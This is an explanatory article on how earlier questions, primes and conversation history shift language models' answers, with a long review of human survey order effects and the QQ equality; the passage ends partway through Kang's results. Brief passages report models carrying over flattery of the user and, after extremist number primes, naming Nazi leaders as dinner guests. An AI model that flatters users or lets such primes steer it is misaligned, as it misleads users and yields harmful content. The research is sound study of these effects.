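# How earlier questions, primes and conversation history change language models' stated preferences and choices

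## What order, priming and history effects are

Order, priming and history effects are changes in a language model's answer to a question caused by earlier text in the same conversation. The earlier text can be another question, one of the model's own answers, a list of unrelated numbers or a record of hours of work. The effects matter most when the question has no correct answer, such as what the model values, which policy it supports or which of two options it would choose.

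Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a description of two applicants for one software job. Candidate K is well qualified but has been out of work for two years. Candidate L is equally qualified but has changed jobs five times in six years. The model answered two yes-or-no questions, one on whether K should get an interview and one on whether L should. When the question about L came second, the probability of "yes" was 56 percentage points lower than when it came first. The probability of "yes" for K was the same in either order. Since the description covers both applicants, the question about K added no facts about L. Even so, a researcher who asked only about L would have reached a different finding from one who asked about K first.

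### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The input text, called the context, includes the system prompt (standing instructions at the top of the conversation), the earlier turns and the current question.

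The model keeps nothing between calls. A chat feels continuous because the software resends the whole transcript at every turn, including the model's earlier answers. In Kang's experiment, the input for the second question contained an instruction to answer in one word, the first question labelled as a user's message, a one-word answer labelled as the model's, and then the second question. A fixed template joined these messages into a single string. Kang computed each answer from the full string and shared no stored state between calls, so the first answer could influence the second only as text in that string.

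Experimenters can write the model's earlier answer themselves, because the model has no other record of what it answered. Kang did this, running each conversation once with a "yes" in the model's first turn and once with a "no".

A fresh context is a conversation that contains no earlier questions or answers, though it may still hold a system prompt. A new chat window does not always provide one, because some assistants have a persistent memory that feeds earlier material back into the context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this memory as one way that text builds up without the user asking for it.

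### The quantity at issue

Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for one of its answers, $h$ for the history that precedes the question and $\varnothing$ for no history. The effect of the history on that answer is

$$\Delta = p(a \mid q, h) - p(a \mid q, \varnothing).$$

The system prompt, the wording and the list of options have to be the same on both sides of the comparison, or $\Delta$ will include their effects as well as the effect of the history. Geng and colleagues use the same comparison for actions, where $a$ is the model's choice of a software tool and the choice implies a stance.

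Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher asks, "Should the city close its main street to cars?" In a fresh context the model puts 0.60 on "Yes", 0.20 on "No" and the remaining 0.20 on other words. Researchers commonly drop the other words and rescale, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Now suppose the researcher first asks whether shops need deliveries by van. The model answers "Yes" to that with probability 0.8. With this "Yes" in the transcript, the probability of closing the street is 0.30; with a "No" there instead, it is 0.80. Averaged over the two possible transcripts, the probability of closing the street is

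$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.40,$$

and $\Delta = 0.40 - 0.75 = -0.35$. Asking about deliveries first has cost the street closure 35 points. The loss comes entirely through the transcripts with a "Yes" in them, since a "No" would have raised support slightly. Kang combined the measured probabilities in the same way, weighting each inserted first answer by how likely the model was to give it.

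Some authors report a change in log-odds, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, because a probability close to 0 or 1 has little room left to move. In the example, the log-odds fall from 1.10 to −0.41. A large change in log-odds can be one that hardly anyone using the model would notice. For example, a rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but is less than one percentage point.

Where token probabilities are not available, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) ran every condition ten times and defined a bias score as the share of a given answer after a history minus its share in a clean conversation. This score estimates $\Delta$ by sampling. Replies vary between identical runs when the program picks tokens at random, so one changed reply is not enough to show that the history had an effect.

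The distribution of answers without history, $p(a \mid q, \varnothing)$, is a useful reference point because other researchers can reproduce it. For most questionnaires, it would be premature to treat it as the model's real opinion and the history as a contaminant, since it still depends on the system prompt, the wording and the format of the reply.

### Names for the effects

A **question-order effect** is a change in the answers to a question caused by the questions that came before it. The two job applicants are an example. The effect also occurs outside preferences. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models gave substantially different probability estimates depending on whether they had to state likelihoods before or after their prior and final beliefs.

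**Priming** is the influence of earlier material on a later answer when that material gives no reason for the answer. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026), three Claude models received various sets of numbers and then named guests for a dinner party. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose similar kinds of guests regardless of the numbers. When the numbers were ones that extremists use as codes, Claude Opus 4.6 shifted towards darker and more authoritarian figures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed only Nazi leaders in a few cases.

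**Carryover is the influence of an earlier turn on a later answer.** A model may also repeat a behaviour because neighbouring questions are similar. For example, it may refuse two requests in a row because both are dangerous. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) separates the two explanations by holding the later question fixed and varying what the model had done just before. A Llama 3.1 model still tended to repeat its previous behaviour, clearly for refusals and flattery of the user, but only weakly for made-up facts.

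One shift can fit several of these names. Two more terms describe its direction: **assimilation** is a shift towards what came before the answer, and **contrast** is a shift away from it. The answers about Kang's applicants show contrast. When K came first, "yes" to both candidates became 56 points less likely. That drop accounts for all of L's loss, so L lost ground in the cases where K had already received a "yes".

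The direction of the effect varies with the model and the prompt. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed a "Yes" or a "No" in the model's first turn, after a question such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. Across 22 open models, the share of question pairs that showed assimilation ranged from 12% to 100%. The 12% came from the same Qwen model that Kang tested, under a system prompt asking it to answer as a member of the public in an opinion survey. When the prompt made it a helpful assistant instead, the share rose to 81%. A forecast that a model will stay consistent with itself is therefore unreliable unless the model has been tested under the prompt in use.

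### Option order and agreement with the user

An **answer-option order effect** is a change in the answers caused by the order in which a single question lists its options. It can appear in a fresh context, with no conversation history. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put census questions to 43 models and found that the models generally tended to pick whichever answer was labelled A. Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the answers were spread close to evenly. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found that nine later models favoured the last option on questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Llama-3.1-8B chose an option more than 20 times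 as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first.

Newer results vary more. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options. For horizons of one to five years, several model families mostly reversed their choice when the two options were swapped. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were small for most models, but gpt-5-mini favoured the last-listed answer by 23 points in a yes/no format and the first-listed one by 16 points when it had to restate its view openly.

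The effect of question order can also depend on the order of the answer options. Kang asked the Qwen model whether Tony Blair and Gordon Brown were honest and trustworthy, using two versions of the answer options. The first listed "yes" as A and "no" as B, and the second listed "no" as A and "yes" as B. Averaged across both versions, Blair gained 49 points from coming second and Brown lost 31. The two shifts added up to 156 points in the first version but only 5 in the second. A study that used only one version would have reported either a very large question-order effect or almost none.

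Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with an opinion the user has expressed, is also a separate effect. In the job-applicant and chess experiments, the user expresses no opinion and nobody asks the model to be consistent. Armstrong and Temkit both make this distinction. It matters in practice because, as Armstrong points out, a method that detects or suppresses the user's influence does not directly apply when the pressure comes from the model's own earlier answer. Deliberate persuasion, which Geng and colleagues study alongside mere reading, belongs with long conversations.

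### When the questionnaire makes the finding

A preference that a study finds in a model may be an effect of the study's own questionnaire. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when a model's results closely match human data. In the study, eight open models played American residents and rated their support for affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home, on a four-point scale. Among 843 real respondents, support fell with proximity by 0.285 points more for homeowners than for renters. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the difference was 0.242 points, close enough to meet the study's standard for equivalence.

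However, half of the simulated interviews asked about the nearby project first, and the gap between owners and renters differed by 0.367 points between the two orders. Since each order had the same number of interviews, the gap works out to about 0.06 when the nearby project came first and about 0.43 when it came second. The simulated gap closely matches the human one only when the two orders are averaged. The human respondents showed no clear shift with question order, although Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether the shift differed between people and models.

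Question format alone can obscure the differences a survey is meant to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the same survey, so an analyst could mistake a format effect for a cultural leaning.

### When history is a good reason to change an answer

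A model has to use its history to be useful in conversation. If a user mentions a nut allergy and four turns later asks for a dessert, the earlier remark ought to change the recommendation. *Lost with a Map* (2026) measures how much models depend on such remarks. In its test cases, the user gave a detail at least three turns earlier and the system never repeated it. Blocking the models from using the words that gave this detail cut their accuracy in choosing the right value from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other stretches of text of the same length had almost no effect.

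A large $\Delta$ can be justified if the history supplies information or instructions that bear on the answer. The formula doesn't measure this, so somebody has to read the earlier text and judge. The judgment is easy on questions with a known answer, because an unrelated exchange doesn't change which answer is correct. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) reports relative drops in accuracy of up to 73% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, after earlier turns of conversation. It also finds that prior context can matter even when it is unrelated to the task.

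Preferences offer no such check, and some cases are open to argument. One could defend the drop for Candidate L if there were only one interview place and K had already taken it, but the description mentions no limit. Consistency is harder to classify, because a person who has just called chess a sport has some reason to apply the same standard in the next answer. Armstrong warns that removing the influence of earlier answers may harm performance on tasks that need consistency across turns. An earlier question can also change what a later one means. "Was the evening a success?" has a narrower meaning after three questions about the food than it does alone, and a respondent who answers the narrower question has made no mistake. Cai and colleagues note that survey researchers have long known that earlier questions affect both how people understand later ones and which considerations come to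 mind.

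## Question-order experiments in human surveys

Pollsters measured order effects in people decades before anyone looked for them in language models. Their main tool is the split-ballot experiment, in which a random half of the sample gets question A and then question B, the other half gets B and then A, and the rest of the interview stays the same.

Two polls from early 1995 show why respondents should be assigned to question orders at random. In January, CBS News found that 20% of Americans had a favourable opinion of Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate. In February, with the same wording, the figure was 40%. The January interview had asked about President Clinton just before Dole, and the February interview about Pat Buchanan, a hard-line conservative. Question order may well explain the jump, as the pollsters came to think, but a month had also passed and different people had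 answered. A split ballot removes both problems by running both orders in the same survey on the same days and randomly assigning each respondent to one of them.

People who are asked a question first are the comparison group for those who are asked it second. "First" usually means first of the pair, since most interviews have already covered other topics by then. The comparison is therefore looser than one with a model that answers in a fresh context, with no earlier questions.

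### Clinton, Gore and four patterns

On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans, "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and the same question about his vice-president, Al Gore. Gallup asked half of them about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* (Widdows, Rani and Pothos, 2023) recounts the results. For Clinton, 50% said "yes" when the question about him came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%.

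With about 501 people in each half, the standard error of the difference for Clinton (the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{501} + \frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{501}} \approx 0.031,$$

or 3.1 percentage points. His 7-point gain is a little over twice that, and luck would produce a gap so large about once in forty surveys. Gore's loss is slightly firmer.

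In this poll, Gore led Clinton by 10 or 11 points whichever man respondents were asked about first. Among those asked about Clinton first, 50% called Clinton honest and 60% called Gore honest. Among those asked about Gore first, the figures were 57% and 68%. The order changed both men's ratings but barely changed the gap between them. Accounts of the poll usually stress that Gore's lead shrank from 18 points, when each man came first, to 3 points, when each came second, but both of those leads compare ratings from different groups of respondents.

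Moore published the poll in 2002 alongside three others that had different results. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017) reprints the figures for all four.

| Share who agreed that … | Respondents | Question came first | Question came second | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 1,002 | 50% | 57% | assimilation |
| Gore is honest | | 68% | 60% | |
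| Newt Gingrich is honest | 1,015 | 41% | 33% | contrast |
| Bob Dole is honest | | 60% | 64% | |
| many or almost all white people dislike black people | 1,004 | 41% | 53% | additive |
| many or almost all black people dislike white people | | 46% | 56% | |
| Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 1,061 | 64% | 52% | subtractive |
| Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible | | 45% | 33% | |

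According to *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), Schuman and Presser had described the first two patterns in 1981, calling assimilation "consistency", and Moore added the other two. The names describe the results without explaining them. They also make the data look tidier than they are. Dole's 4-point rise is small enough to be chance, so the evidence for contrast in that poll comes mostly from Gingrich's fall. In *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, Wang and Busemeyer (2013) built one formal model to account for all four patterns, and its precise prediction is known as the QQ equality.

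### Foreign reporters and happy marriages

The best-known order effect is much larger than Clinton's 7 points. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should let in communist reporters to send news back to their home countries. Among those who had first answered whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said so. Hyman and Sheatsley published the result in 1950, and Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, the effect was considerably smaller. The 36-point difference comes from Americans at the start of the Cold War, and there is no reason to expect the same number from another population.

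Question order can also change how answers relate to each other without changing the average answer. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life. The two answers had a correlation of 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. Asking about marriage first can lead happily married people to report higher life satisfaction and unhappily married people to report lower, so a researcher who looks only at the average may miss the effect.

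In the same study, some respondents read a one-sentence introduction that announced the two questions together, then answered the same questions in the same order, with marriage first. For them, the strong correlation fell to 0.18.

### Why an earlier question changes a later answer

People usually answer from what comes to mind rather than from everything they know, and an earlier question makes some considerations easier to recall. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a December 2008 poll in which 88% of people were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when the question came right after one about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% without the Bush question. If recall causes the difference, the later answer should shift toward whatever the recalled material supports, and people who would have thought of that material anyway shouldn't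 change their answers.

Recall explains why the correlation between marriage and life satisfaction rose to 0.67. It could also explain the additive pattern, since someone who has just thought about hostility in one group can easily recall examples of hostility. It can't explain the correlation of 0.18, because reminding people of their marriage should not make them give it less weight when they judge their lives.

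Another explanation is that people try to be consistent, or at least fair. In 1947, 23% of Americans would let labour unions spend money on election campaigns when asked about unions first, and 14% would let businesses do so when asked about businesses first. When the same questions came second, support fell to 16% for unions and rose to 24% for businesses. Schuman and Ludwig argued in 1983 that the second question reminds people of a norm of evenhandedness, under which anyone who grants a right to one side should grant it to its rival.

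This account predicts no effect among people who favour neither side, because they have nothing to even out. Stark and colleagues tested this with 11 samples from ten countries between 2013 and 2015. In seven samples, people favoured one side, and in six of those the less popular side gained from coming second. In the United States, where businesses were less popular, they gained 5.1 points and unions lost 5.6. In Denmark and Taiwan, where businesses were more popular, unions gained 5.2 points. The exception was Iceland, where businesses were already more popular but still gained 4.3 points from following unions. The four samples with no clear favourite showed no significant shift. Overall, this is good evidence for the fairness account, which predicts both the absences and the reversals.

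Fairness cannot fully explain these effects. In Moore's poll on race, the share who thought that many white people dislike black people rose from 41% to 53% when the question came after one about black people. Adjusting towards the answer about black people, which stood at 46%, would have raised the share to 46% at most. Gallup also found a pull towards consistency in questions about affirmative action for women and for racial minorities, but only white men's answers changed with the order.

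The rules of conversation suggest an explanation that works in the opposite direction. People avoid repeating what they have just said, and they assume that a new question asks for something new. Someone who has described their marriage and is then asked about their life may take the question to mean the rest of their life. That would explain the 0.18, because the introduction made the two questions look like parts of one conversation. On this explanation, a general answer should move away from a specific one when the respondent sees the two as belonging together. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, ran three experiments to find out when a general answer moves towards the preceding specific one and when it moves away. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* applies the idea to the economy, using telephone interviews with 913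 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho. Their answers about the state's economy changed when a similar question about the local economy came first.

Researchers have long applied the same reasoning to a pair of survey questions on abortion. In a 1979 American survey, 61% of respondents would allow a legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children when that question came first, but only 48% would when it followed a question about a serious defect in the baby. Answers to the question about the defect hardly depended on the order. Respondents may have taken the question about not wanting more children to exclude the medical case they had just considered. Or not wanting more children may have seemed a weak reason after a strong one, as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one.

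Both explanations work only if people consider a birth defect a better reason for abortion than the married woman's. But in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, Stark and colleagues found that about as many people accepted one reason as the other, and support for the married woman still fell by 3.4 to 10.7 points when her case came second. Bishop and colleagues had already raised a doubt in 1985. When they asked people why they favoured or opposed abortion in her case, nobody mentioned birth defects. The drop reached 21 points in Germany and appeared in 13 of 14 recent samples, all but Japan's, though it was only marginally significant in one of the 13. This is one of the most dependable order effects in the literature, but it still has no satisfactory explanation.

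Schwarz and Bless (1991), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, try to explain both assimilation and contrast with a single model. To judge something, a person forms a picture of it and a standard to compare it with. The judgment moves towards earlier material if the person includes that material in the picture, and away from it if the person excludes it and uses it as the standard. In their 1992 experiment, thinking about politicians caught in a scandal lowered people's trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in particular other politicians. On this model, people include the disgraced politicians in their picture of politicians in general, because they belong to that group, but use them as a standard when judging another individual.

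The model is harder to apply to Moore's polls. Clinton is not part of Gore, which would lead one to expect contrast, but the poll showed assimilation. People may have thought of the two men as one administration, but Gingrich and Dole both led the Republicans in Congress, and the poll about them showed contrast. To predict the direction, a researcher would have to know beforehand how people group the names. Schwarz and Bless (2007) also describe other processes, such as how hard it was to recall something, the feeling that the subject evokes, and deliberate correction for an influence the person has noticed. Since each of these can produce assimilation or contrast, the direction of a shift doesn't reveal which process caused it.

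### How large the effects are and how far they reach

The classic question pairs became well known because their results were striking, so they are a poor guide to order effects in ordinary questionnaires. *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys* describes five order experiments inside two surveys about privacy. Four of the five changed the answers to the questions involved, in both surveys. Answers to attitude questions later in the questionnaire did not change. Question order also did not change how people's attitudes related to their backgrounds, and it had no consistent effect on how well the answers matched whether a household had mailed back its census form. Order effects seem to be common between related questions but do not seem to spread far through a questionnaire.

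Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, looked for order effects across an entire Facebook survey that showed its questions in random order. Moving a question from the beginning to the end changed the average answer by at most about 0.3 standard deviations. About 10% of the possible pairs of neighbouring questions showed some effect of the first on the second, usually below 0.2 standard deviations, though these results depended on how the researchers divided the questions into pairs. In a follow-up with more than 12,000 people in four countries, average answers under two largely fixed orders differed from those under a random order by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations.

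Zhang and colleagues call these effects small, and most of them are. But the upper limit of 0.3 standard deviations equals 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, which is twice Clinton's gain. Some of the 90% of pairs reported as having no effect may also have had weak ones, because the method sets weak effects to exactly zero. The survey is good evidence against large effects throughout a questionnaire, but it does not rule out many effects the size of the one in the Clinton poll.

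Question-order effects can be weaker when people hold strong opinions or see both questions together. In *How does question order impact survey responses?*, Jones (2024) had 2,000 American adults rate both major parties on a scale from −3 to +3. People rated their own party about half a point lower if they had just rated the other one. Firm partisans shifted less than people who leaned towards a party. When both questions appeared on one screen, the order made no significant difference.

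Question order affects comparisons between groups less than it affects the levels themselves. Stark and colleagues correlated countries' results when a question came first with their results when it came second. For the four questions on campaign money and abortion, the correlations were 0.97, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.99. Comparisons between countries would have been nearly the same with either order, but the estimate of how many Germans support abortion for the married woman would have differed by 21 points. Schell and Oswald (2013) found personality questionnaires similarly robust to item order. A personality score adds up many answers, so small shifts can cancel out. Because they have been replicated, the classic question-order effects are also better supported than many findings about social priming, which later teams failed to reproduce.

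### From people to language models

Gallup could observe each respondent in only one question order, because a person who has heard the question about Clinton cannot then answer as if they hadn't. The 7 points are therefore a difference between two groups of people. The poll would have looked the same whether 20% of respondents would have switched to "yes" and 13% to "no", or 7% to "yes" and nobody to "no". Averages can also hide which respondents change their answers, as with the white men in Gallup's affirmative-action poll.

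A researcher can ask one language model the questions in both orders, starting from the same text each time, so there is no need to make two groups of people comparable. The runs can be repeated as often as the budget allows, but a thousand runs still come from one respondent. They estimate the effect precisely for that model under that prompt. A small standard error doesn't show whether the effect would hold for another model, or for the same model under a different system prompt. In Armstrong's tests, changing the system prompt was enough to reverse the usual direction of the effect.

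Researchers can test the psychological explanations on language models. The fairness account, for example, predicts no order effect in a model that treats unions and businesses alike in fresh contexts. If a model fit this prediction, its pattern of answers would resemble people's, but that would not show that it shares their reasons. It is riskier to assume that order effects stay local in models, as they do in people. Halfway through an interview, a respondent may have forgotten how it began, but a model that answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation receives the first question again, word for word, along with the fiftieth.

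## Asking two questions in both orders: formal models and a first test

Gallup recorded two answers from each respondent in its poll on Bill Clinton and Al Gore, so the data show which answers people gave together as well as how the average for each question changed with question order. Wang and Busemeyer tabulated the pairs of answers from the 879 people who said "yes" or "no" about both men.

| Who is honest? | Clinton asked first (447 people) | Gore asked first (432 people) |
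|---|---|---|
| both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Clinton but not Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Gore but not Clinton | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **Answers disagree** | **22.1%** | **22.5%** |

When Gore came first, more people called both men honest and fewer called neither honest. But the share who gave the two men different answers hardly moved. The QQ equality (short for "quantum question") is the prediction that this share is the same in both orders. Call the questions A and B, and let $D_{AB}$ be the probability that the two answers disagree when A comes first:

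$$D_{AB} = p_{AB}(\text{yes to A, no to B}) + p_{AB}(\text{no to A, yes to B}).$$

With $D_{BA}$ defined the same way for the reverse order, the equality is $D_{AB} = D_{BA}$. It allows order effects but restricts their form, because any rise in "yes" to both must come with an equal fall in "no" to both. Probability theory alone doesn't require this, since the two orders involve different respondents.

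One poll can't test the equality precisely. With 447 and 432 people, chance alone typically produces a gap of 2.8 percentage points between the two shares, so a real gap of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Stronger evidence comes from *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014), which tested the equality on 72 datasets. It held closely across them, even though most showed order effects. According to Inside Science, a news service, the datasets came from four Gallup polls, 66 Pew surveys and two laboratory experiments. Each national survey had between 651 and 3,006 participants.

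A clear exception is the Gallup poll about Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, where the answers to the two questions differed 34% of the time in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the interviewers read out the gambling or bribery charges against each player just before asking about him. The derivation of the equality assumes that only the first answer changes the context for the second, but here new information changed it too. Moore had published these data a decade earlier, so Wang and Busemeyer were explaining a known result. Still, their explanation implies that the equality should also fail when other material separates the two questions. Costello and Watts report in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* that it does not appear to hold for questions that aren't consecutive.

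### Why a quantum model predicts the equality

Wang and Busemeyer's model, which can be drawn on a sheet of paper, applies the rules for calculating probabilities in quantum physics to opinions. They make no claim about physics in the brain.

The model represents a person's opinion as an arrow of length 1. The Clinton question is a pair of perpendicular lines through the arrow's tail, one for "yes" and one for "no". The Gore question is another such pair, at an angle to the first. The probability of each answer is the squared length of the arrow's perpendicular projection onto that answer's line. After the person answers, the arrow rotates onto the line for the answer given. This new position determines the probabilities for the next question, so the order of the questions matters.

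In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the starting arrow gives a 0.70 chance of a "yes" for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each is asked about first. The two pairs of lines are 45 degrees apart, so whatever the first answer is, the chance of a "yes" to the second question is 0.50. Gore's lead therefore disappears when each man is asked about second, which is an exaggerated version of what Gallup found.

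On a flat sheet, the chance that the second answer differs from the first depends only on the angle between the two pairs of lines. That chance is therefore the same after a "yes" as after a "no", and the same in both orders, which implies the equality. But the flat version doesn't fit the Gallup data. Of the respondents who had just said "yes" to Clinton, 8% said "no" to Gore, while 38% of those who had just said "no" to Clinton said "yes" to Gore.

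The full model has more dimensions, and an answer can be a plane or a larger space instead of a line. The switching rates can then differ, but the equality still holds. The arrow, as it stood before any question, has one shadow on "yes to Clinton" and another on "yes to Gore". The probability of disagreement equals the squared distance between the tips of those two shadows. That distance is the same measured from either tip, so the probability is the same whichever question comes first.

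The extra dimensions also make the model harder to refute. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives stricter equations for the version with one line per answer, and most of the datasets it examines fail them, including some that satisfy the QQ equality. Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* calls the 2014 confirmation spectacular but says it is far from clear which feature of quantum theory produces the equality, so it is hard to know what the result shows about thinking. The equality probably doesn't extend to three questions, or to questions with three answers.

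People who answer question A, then B, then A again often give the same answer to A both times. In the standard quantum model, answering B should disturb the opinion about A, and *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the model cannot produce both stable repeated answers and order effects for the same questions. Busemeyer and Wang (2017) replied in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, reporting that an experiment on 325 people and 12 sets of issues supported the quantum prediction.

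### Copying the first answer

A much simpler rule satisfies the equality exactly. Suppose that with probability $r$ a respondent copies the first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Let $u$ be the probability of "yes" to A in first place and $v$ the probability of "yes" to B in first place. When B comes second, its probability of "yes" is

$$ru + (1-r)v,$$

which differs from $v$ by $r(u-v)$. By the same reasoning, A shifts by $r(v-u)$ when it comes second. The two shifts are equal in size and opposite in direction, and each answer moves towards the other.

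The answers can disagree only when the respondent doesn't copy, so

$$D_{AB} = (1-r)\,[\,u(1-v) + (1-u)v\,].$$

Exchanging $u$ and $v$ leaves this expression unchanged, so $D_{AB} = D_{BA}$ for every value of $r$. Kang proves this equality and tests it on a language model in the same paper.

Now take the published Gallup figures, with Clinton at $u = 0.50$ and Gore at $v = 0.68$. Gore's shift was −0.08, so $r \times (0.50 - 0.68) = -0.08$ and $r$ is about 0.44. The rule then predicts a shift of +0.08 for Clinton, who in fact gained 0.07. It predicts disagreement of

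$$0.56 \times (0.50 \times 0.32 + 0.50 \times 0.68) = 0.28$$

in both orders, against the observed 0.221 and 0.225. The direction of both shifts, their nearly equal size and the match between the two orders all fit. The level of disagreement is too high.

That last failure is less serious than it looks, because the poll gives only a rough estimate of $r$. Gore's shift has a standard error of about 3 points, so $r$ could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. If $r$ is 0.55, predicted disagreement falls to 0.225 and the predicted shifts are 10 points each way. Chance could then explain the difference between the predicted and observed shifts for both men.

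The rule fits worse when the second answers are split by the first. Of the 103 people who had just said "no" about Gore, 11 said "yes" about Clinton, while the rule with $r = 0.55$ predicts about 25. People who distrust one of these politicians tend to distrust the other, whether or not they copy their first answer, but the rule ignores differences between people.

The model fits better if we divide the sample into two groups. Suppose half the respondents are trusting and would call Clinton honest with probability 0.72 and Gore with probability 0.90, while for the other half the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.46. The averages are still 0.50 and 0.68. If everyone repeats their first answer with probability 0.44, the shifts remain 8 points each way, but disagreement drops to about 0.224 in both orders. I chose these numbers to fit, so they are not evidence that Americans were divided this way.

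The example shows that a varied population can follow the copying rule and still satisfy the equality. Kang proves more generally that the equality holds for the whole sample if it holds within every group and each group makes up the same share of the sample in both orders.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless reject the copying rule for people. If people copy at a similar rate across surveys, answers that start further apart should shift more, but the correlation between predicted and observed shifts across the human data was only 0.04. Copying can also only pull answers together, whereas in Moore's polls the answers about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole moved apart, and both answers about racial hostility rose.

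Richer versions of the rule may do better. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* presents a class of repeat-choice models that predict the equality, or make it very likely, and account for the data about as well as the quantum model. It also argues that pooling all the respondents, as Wang and colleagues did, leads researchers to wrongly reject some classical models. Costello and Watts offer a different classical account, in which people judge by sampling their memories, with occasional errors, and the first question primes the second. Their model also explains two regularities in people's probability estimates, which they argue the quantum model cannot explain.

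Several explanations therefore remain possible when the equality holds, but a violation can rule some of them out. Suppose that people copy a "yes" from the first question to the second with probability 0.6 but a "no" with probability only 0.3, perhaps because they like to agree. With the Gallup starting figures, the share of people giving different answers to the two questions would then be 0.302 with Clinton first and 0.248 with Gore first. Copying both answers at the same rate would not produce this 5-point gap.

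### Reading both answers from a language model

Kang searched the literature up to July 2026 and found no earlier test of the QQ equality on a language model answering in a real sequence of turns. The procedure for one pair of questions has five steps.

1. Ask question A, with its two options labelled by the letters A and B, and read the probability of each letter as the next token. Rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.
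2. Make two copies of the transcript. Write one letter as the model's reply in the first copy and the other letter in the second.
3. Ask question B in each copy and read the probabilities again. Weight each result by the probability of the first answer that led to it.
4. Start again with question B first.
5. Repeat everything with the letters swapped, so that the letter that stood for "yes" now stands for "no". Translate the letters back into their meanings and average the two versions equally.

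For example, suppose the model says "yes" to question A with probability 0.9. If it says "yes" to A, it then says "no" to question B with probability 0.2. If it says "no" to A, it then says "yes" to B with probability 0.5. Then $D_{AB} = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.23$.

Step 2 gives Kang a second answer even after first answers that the model would almost never give. Gallup, by contrast, never learned how a person who trusted Clinton would have answered about Gore after saying they didn't. Asking each question separately and multiplying the probabilities would miss the order effect, because that method assumes the first answer doesn't influence the second.

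Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on the small Qwen model. Ten came from human surveys. For three more, Kang changed the names in such questions, replacing the Americans with Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorised famous poll results. The last five were new, including the pair about job applicants, and used "Yes" and "No" as answers, with no letters to swap.

All 18 pairs ran under a direct instruction to answer a series of judgment questions. Eight pairs also ran under a survey persona, in which the system prompt asked for the answer an average adult American respondent would have given in a given year.

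The measurements passed their technical checks. Tokens other than the two permitted answers never had more than about 0.00002% of the probability. Kang also had the model generate 200 conversations in each order for each of a few question pairs chosen in advance, and the answers agreed with the calculated probabilities.

### All-or-nothing answers

Kang counted the equality as satisfied when $D_{AB}$ and $D_{BA}$ differed by no more than 2 percentage points. Under the direct instruction, five pairs passed and 13 failed. Three of the five passed because the order had almost no effect (their two shifts added up to less than 1 point).

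The other two passed despite large order effects. In one of them, a pair from the human surveys, the model always gave the same answer to both questions, whichever came first, so the equality held exactly. Yet it said "yes" to both 39% of the time in one order and never in the other. Full copying, with $r = 1$, would produce this pattern, although Kang stresses that other mechanisms could too.

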